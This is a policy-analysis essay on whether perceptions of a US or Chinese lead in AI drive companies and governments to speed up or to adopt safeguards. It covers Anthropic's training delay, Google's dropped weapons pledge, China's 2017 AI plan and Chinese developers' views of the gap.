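On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to give the company time to secure its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and improve the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

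In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but still argues for slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to people who worry about China as being that there are other ways to hold it back and that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

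Amodei and Trump both believed that the United States was ahead of China, but Trump thought the lead was a reason to avoid a precaution, while Amodei thought it made taking one possible.

The six-week delay is shorter than any measured lead. It is a bit under half of the 93 days in Raschka's December comparison, and about a sixth of an eight-month lead. It also applies to only one company, so if Anthropic waits while OpenAI and Google carry on, the American lead over China hardly changes. Amodei himself assessed the disadvantage relative to his American competitors, which he said were "rarely more than a few months apart". His belief about China probably had little effect on the length of the delay, and his belief about OpenAI probably had more.

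Lifland's modelling also suggests that the delay set Anthropic back only slightly. He estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The delay may also have had some commercial value, because the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when a reputation for care was worth a lot.

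Fear of a rival may even have contributed to the delay, because a company that expects spies to steal its model has a reason to finish its defences before training it. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by copying American models without permission. Amodei did not say whom he wanted to protect the weights from, but someone who believes Chinese rivals are doing this would presumably think of China.

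Anthropic stresses how close China is when it wants tighter chip controls, and how far ahead America is when it wants a slower pace. In a May 2026 paper arguing for stronger chip controls, it said that democracies had a "substantial lead in compute". The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that the company expected Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but warned that Chinese laboratories were still close to the frontier. Both claims can be true, since the one about China's closeness is mostly about models and the one about America's lead is mostly about chips. Amodei has linked chip controls to safety since early 2025, which makes the safety argument look less like an excuse invented for the occasion.

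### Google and OpenAI

In February 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Demis Hassabis and another Google executive gave the global competition for leadership in AI as a reason and said that "democracies should lead in AI development", but they didn't claim that China was ahead.

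Google's decision to drop its pledge fits the claim better than anything Anthropic has done, because Google removed a restriction and cited the rivalry when explaining why. But Google had good business reasons to drop the pledge regardless of what DeepSeek did. It had made the pledge in 2018 after its staff protested against a military contract, and by 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all begun working with the American military. Five months after Google dropped the pledge, the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million.

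OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The rule doesn't mention China, and the other developer could be Chinese or American. American companies often release models soon after each other, so an American competitor seems at least as likely as a Chinese one to trigger the rule.

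OpenAI has become more cautious in public since it invoked China throughout its suggestions for the Action Plan. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that by September 2026 Altman and leaders at Google were among the industry leaders who supported a coordinated slowdown. China had not fallen behind in the meantime, and its best models had, if anything, narrowed the gap. The companies became more willing to slow down because AI itself had begun to frighten them, as Roussel's model of racing and pausing would predict.

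The companies risk little by supporting a slowdown that the president has refused to organise, and Trump's allies called their appeals self-serving. A coordinated slowdown would also protect each company from its competitors. Still, if belief in a close Chinese rival mainly drove these companies, we would expect them to have asked for faster development instead.

### Ahead, close or behind

Sorting the decisions by what the people making them said about their position gives:

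| Stated belief | Faster, or fewer precautions | Pace at home unchanged | Slower, or more precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| We are ahead | AI Action Plan; order called off in May 2026; refusal to slow down in September 2026 | Chip export controls, 2022 | Order signed in June 2026; Anthropic's delay |
| The contest is open | Google drops its weapons pledge | – | – |
| We are behind | Replicator drones; proposed delay to EU rules | – | – |

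The table leaves out the veto of SB 1047 and the repeal of Biden's order, because neither Newsom nor the Republican platform gave a foreign rival as the reason.

Some people who thought they were ahead sped up, some slowed down, and some did neither, so that belief alone is a poor guide to what they did. Both cases in the bottom row fit the claim's prediction, but in one, China's lead was in numbers of weapons, and in the other, the main rival was a democracy. In none of the cases did an American official drop a safety rule because he thought China had better AI. Critics and politicians talk most about that version of the claim, but Western governments have hardly had occasion to test it.

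The table relies on what leaders said in public, and Trump might be more worried about China in private than he admits.

The table also covers only announced decisions. Garekar describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation. If a senator decides not to introduce a safety bill because a lobbyist told him it would help China, that decision may leave no public record.

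## Whether belief in an American lead drives China

Chinese officials and company heads have said for years that the United States is ahead in AI. If people speed up because they think a foreign rival leads, China should have sped up too, even though its rival is a democracy. American leaders seldom think they are behind, so China is a better case for studying the effects of believing a rival leads. It can't be used to study the effects of a false belief, because the United States really has been ahead. Chinese ministries also rarely explain how they reach decisions, so outsiders rely on published plans and a few anonymous advisers.

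The most important of those plans is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan's goals are for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set a target for the core AI industry's yearly output to pass 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) by 2020. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, calculated that this was ten times the output expected for 2017.

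### How much AlphaGo mattered

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game from China. In May 2017 it also beat Ke Jie of China, then the best player in the world. The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of that match. The State Council's plan came out two months later, and many writers have since called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

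The evidence for this comes mostly from two unnamed professors who had advised the government. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI* reports that they told The New York Times the Go defeats had influenced the plan. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*, Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) and Ding's report all rely on the same article. The professors were in a good position to know, but nobody else can check what officials told them. In his book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee also writes of a Sputnik moment, but he attributes it to the match against Ke Jie. That match was probably too late to have started the plan, which the State Council finished on 8 July.

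The order of events suggests that AlphaGo sped up a policy that already existed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | State Council guideline on "Internet+", a campaign to bring the internet into more industries |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Three-year plan for AI |
| July 2016 | List of 15 national science "megaprojects", without AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
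| February 2017 | The government adds AI to the megaprojects |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan |

The *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* of May 2016 came only two months after AlphaGo's first victory, and its opening lines, in CSET's translation, state that it was written to carry out the 2015 guideline. The July list also fits poorly with the Sputnik story. If the Go match had alarmed China's leaders as much as Sputnik alarmed Washington, they would probably have put AI on the list four months later, although they may have settled the list before the match.

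An article by Pan Yunhe, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, shows what one influential adviser was thinking. The academy proposed the AI megaproject, and Pan later headed the committee that advised on carrying out the 2017 plan, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) mentions that AlphaGo had shocked the media, but he spends much more space on the spread of sensors and data and on China's needs in cities, factories and hospitals. He may have emphasized these arguments because he thought they would look better in an engineering journal than an appeal to wounded pride.

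AlphaGo clearly impressed the Chinese military. Ding describes an April 2016 workshop where military thinkers discussed what the match meant for command decisions. A publication from the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, then argued that AlphaGo had shown AI's "enormous potential" in combat command, according to *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. These officers were interested in what the technology could do, and they might have been just as interested if a Chinese company had built it.

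### Learning from American plans

American strategy papers may have influenced the 2017 plan more than AlphaGo did. Ding notes that Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" rose sharply after the White House's first report, and that several analysts saw similarities between the American reports and the Chinese plan. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) accused China of copying America's plan. The CNAS report, whose author made four trips to China in 2018, found that government bodies there routinely translated and analysed American reports on AI.

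Ding warns that Americans who see the Chinese plan as a reaction to their own may be mirror-imaging, or assuming that China thinks as they do, as analysts did when assessing Soviet bombers. Governments also borrow from each other for reasons other than fear. A ministry writing its first national AI strategy would naturally look at an existing one, and the United States had just published the most detailed.

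But some Chinese writers did describe a contest. A 2017 book by researchers at Tencent and a government institute, translated by Ding, presented the United States as defending its lead. The researchers wanted China to move from "running after" to "setting the pace". They also saw the European Union, Japan and Britain as rivals. In 2018 a lecturer told China's top legislators that Germany, France and Russia had national AI strategies too, as DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* shows.

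If the American reports did help to produce the Chinese plan, the two countries escalated their rivalry over AI without anyone intending it. The White House wrote about AI largely for Americans, Chinese officials responded with a plan to lead the world by 2030, and that plan set off the first wave of American warnings about China.

### The reasons in the plan

The 2017 plan reflected a belief that China was behind. It said there was "still a gap" between China and developed countries, listed weaknesses in basic theory, algorithms, chips and talent, and set a target of drawing level by 2020. It also called AI a new focus of international competition.

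But competition is only one of the reasons they gave. They also hoped AI would revive economic growth, help care for an ageing population and keep society stable, partly by watching for unrest. They mentioned neither AlphaGo nor the United States when explaining why China needed a plan. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, presented the plan as part of a general strategy of growth through innovation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise traces the plan to China's economic strategy at the time.

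In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), Creemers, Triolo and colleagues also suggest a bureaucratic motive. The Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence, and the plan gave it a new office and a role in a fashionable technology. Creemers thinks the plan was "not a moonshot", because it had dozens of goals and little explanation of how to reach them. China would probably have had some kind of AI plan even if its leaders had thought they were winning, though the timetable might have been less hurried.

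A year later some Chinese experts thought the country had caught up. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University called AI a race of "two giants", and the CNAS report found that Chinese officials and companies thought they had largely closed the gap in research and commercial products. They were too optimistic by Ding's measure, which put China's AI potential at about half of America's. Even so, that October President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China must be in the front ranks of AI research and depend less on foreign technology.

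This resembles what the United States did after the missile gap disappeared, but it is a weaker test because Chinese opinion was divided. Officials still worried about chips, software and top researchers. The Wuzhen Institute, a government-connected think tank, had written in January 2018 that China trailed the United States on most AI indicators, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*.

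The effect of a perceived American lead is easier to see in weapons. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School describes how the 1991 Gulf War shocked Chinese leaders, who realised that their army was decades behind and ordered it to prepare for high-tech warfare. Bequelin thinks that two later shocks, the capture of an American spy plane in 2001 and Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013, also helped speed up programmes such as China's own satellite navigation system. All three events were more frightening than losing at Go because they showed the Chinese what the United States could do to them.

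### What Chinese developers say about the gap

On 10 January 2026, leading Chinese AI developers met in Beijing at the AGI-Next conference. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said that people who thought Chinese models had overtaken American ones were probably wrong. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates him as saying that "our gap might still be widening", because American companies keep most of their models closed and China's success with open ones is misleading. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* has the milder "may not have narrowed". Semafor's headline, *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026), leaves out the "might".

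Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at below 20%. He called even 20% "very optimistic", John Liu reports in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

The speakers mainly blamed a shortage of computing power. Lin estimated that the United States had ten to 100 times as much as China. American companies could use much of theirs for research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba needed most of its own to serve existing customers. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives also named American export controls. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, pointed to China's lack of advanced machines for printing chips, but thought culture mattered too. He said Chinese teams can usually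 reproduce an idea within months of someone proving it works, but too few take risks on unproven ones.

There is some reason to believe these admissions, because Zhipu had joined the Hong Kong stock exchange only days earlier and Tang had an obvious incentive to sound confident instead. But a company that complains about a chip shortage may hope the government will help it get more chips.

By the autumn the mood had changed. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Chinese laboratories were catching up by becoming more efficient, and China Daily called the gap the smallest on record. The companies seem to have pushed harder as they caught up, since in September a DeepSeek researcher wrote of having no choice but to join the arms race. If feeling behind drove them, they might have eased off a little instead. Competition between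 Chinese companies could explain this without reference to the United States. Tang described Zhipu, Alibaba and Moonshot as constantly chasing one another.

If a shortage of chips is what limits a worried company, it won't gain much by skipping safety tests that use little computing power. But a laboratory that can barely serve its customers will also have few chips to spare for safety research.

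### Whether China is racing to AGI

Much of the argument about whether China is "racing" comes from confusing ordinary AI with AGI, or China's government with its companies.

The government's published plans give little sign of a race to AGI. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the main national programme for spreading AI through the economy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, commits the country only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI also sounds less dramatic than the English one, because it suggests a technology with many uses, like electricity. Pan Yunhe wrote in 2016 that machines were unlikely to surpass human general intelligence within 60 years, though he may have changed his mind.

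Nor has the government pooled the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke add that there is no sign of a huge investment like the Manhattan Project, and that most influential advisers in China doubt AGI is close. Even the American commission that wanted its own Manhattan Project has since published a research paper, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), that describes China differently, as a country that has gone "all in" on open models and wants as many people as possible to use them.

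Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. At the January conference Tang discussed superintelligence and the possibility of conscious machines. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, argued that fear must not stop progress and that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, which is a reason to build it whoever is ahead.

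These companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Transformer compared it with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Transformer also quotes experts who think Chinese developers are competing on efficiency and adoption because they can't afford to rely entirely on building larger models. This has become less true. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes Chinese companies moving into very large models despite American restrictions.

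China's spending on chips may be a sign that the state is racing, but China needs chips for phones, cars and missiles as well as for AI. In October 2017 the science ministry announced a project to build, by 2021, an AI chip 20 times better than one of Nvidia's. Ding reports that a national chip fund had raised more than $20 billion by early 2018, and in 2024 the government added a third round of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. But the fund grew out of a 2014 policy, before AlphaGo.

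Military programmes are better evidence of a race, though not of a race to AGI. In early 2018 the defence ministry set up two research centres for AI and unmanned systems, each of which soon had more than 100 researchers. That October Major General Ding Xiangrong said China should use AI and information technology to "narrow the gap" with the most advanced armed forces. The CNAS report found that Chinese strategists saw an advantage in being behind. They expected the United States to keep spending on aircraft carriers and other mature weapons, and thought China could go straight to cheap autonomous ones, such as unmanned submarines that threaten the carriers.

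Some Chinese officials were worried about an AI arms race. Fu Ying, a senior legislator, called in 2018 for countries to cooperate against the dangers of AI, and a government think tank warned against an arms race. China also told the United Nations that it supported banning lethal autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have affected almost nothing. The CNAS report doesn't treat this as proof that the officials were lying, since governments often regret an arms race while taking part in it.

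A government that thinks it is behind in one contest can choose to compete in another. China's leaders have responded to the American lead with chips, cheap models and autonomous weapons, but apparently not with a state project to build AGI. A secret crash programme is possible but would be hard to hide, as Katzke and Futerman argued about an American one.

### What elite students think

Surveys of Chinese opinion on these subjects are rare. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students in April 2024, about half from Tsinghua and half from Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Many of their graduates go on to run ministries and companies.

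| Statement or proposal | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% |
| The world should pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35% | 43% |

The students were optimistic about AI but still wanted rules for it. Only 17% thought it could threaten humanity's existence. They were less supportive of a pause than Americans, of whom 58–61% supported one in a YouGov poll a year earlier. Some students may have disliked the idea because a worldwide pause would have preserved the American lead. But Corvino and Li didn't ask who was ahead, and a simpler explanation is that the students weren't very worried about AI.

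The students may also have given politically safe answers. They took part through online forums open only to students at their university, and gave Corvino and Li their WeChat IDs to get paid. Support for regulation and support for cooperation both match the government's position. The survey took place before DeepSeek's success, and students at two Beijing universities can't represent the rest of China.

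### Rules from a country that felt behind

Chinese regulators began writing rules for AI in 2021 and continued after ChatGPT made the American lead obvious. They issued rules for generative AI in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. In 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety, and in February 2025 Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Feeling behind didn't stop China from regulating, although Angela Zhang thinks its rules offer the public little protection.

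Belief in an American lead may have loosened China's AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment describes the years from 2017 to early 2020, just after China set out to catch up, as a time of minimal regulation, though few other countries had AI rules then either. In April 2023, regulators drafted rules requiring companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. By July they required only effective steps to improve its accuracy, and they exempted models that companies didn't offer to the public. Officials who had just seen ChatGPT had a reason to go easier on Chinese developers. But no developer could have met the original requirement, so regulators would have had to change it whichever country was ahead.

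American talk of a race could also weaken people in China who want more safety rules. Samm Sacks, the New America researcher, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant in one meeting had complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

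This is plausible, because an official who wants to block a safety rule in Beijing can cite the American plan just as lobbyists in Washington cite China. But it is a single remark by an unnamed person, and an American critic of the race narrative made it public. The participant may also have hoped that the Americans in the room would take the complaint home. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for governing AI that called for international cooperation on safety. To show that American rhetoric did damage, researchers would need to find a safeguard that Chinese officials weakened or dropped because of it, and nobody has yet named one.
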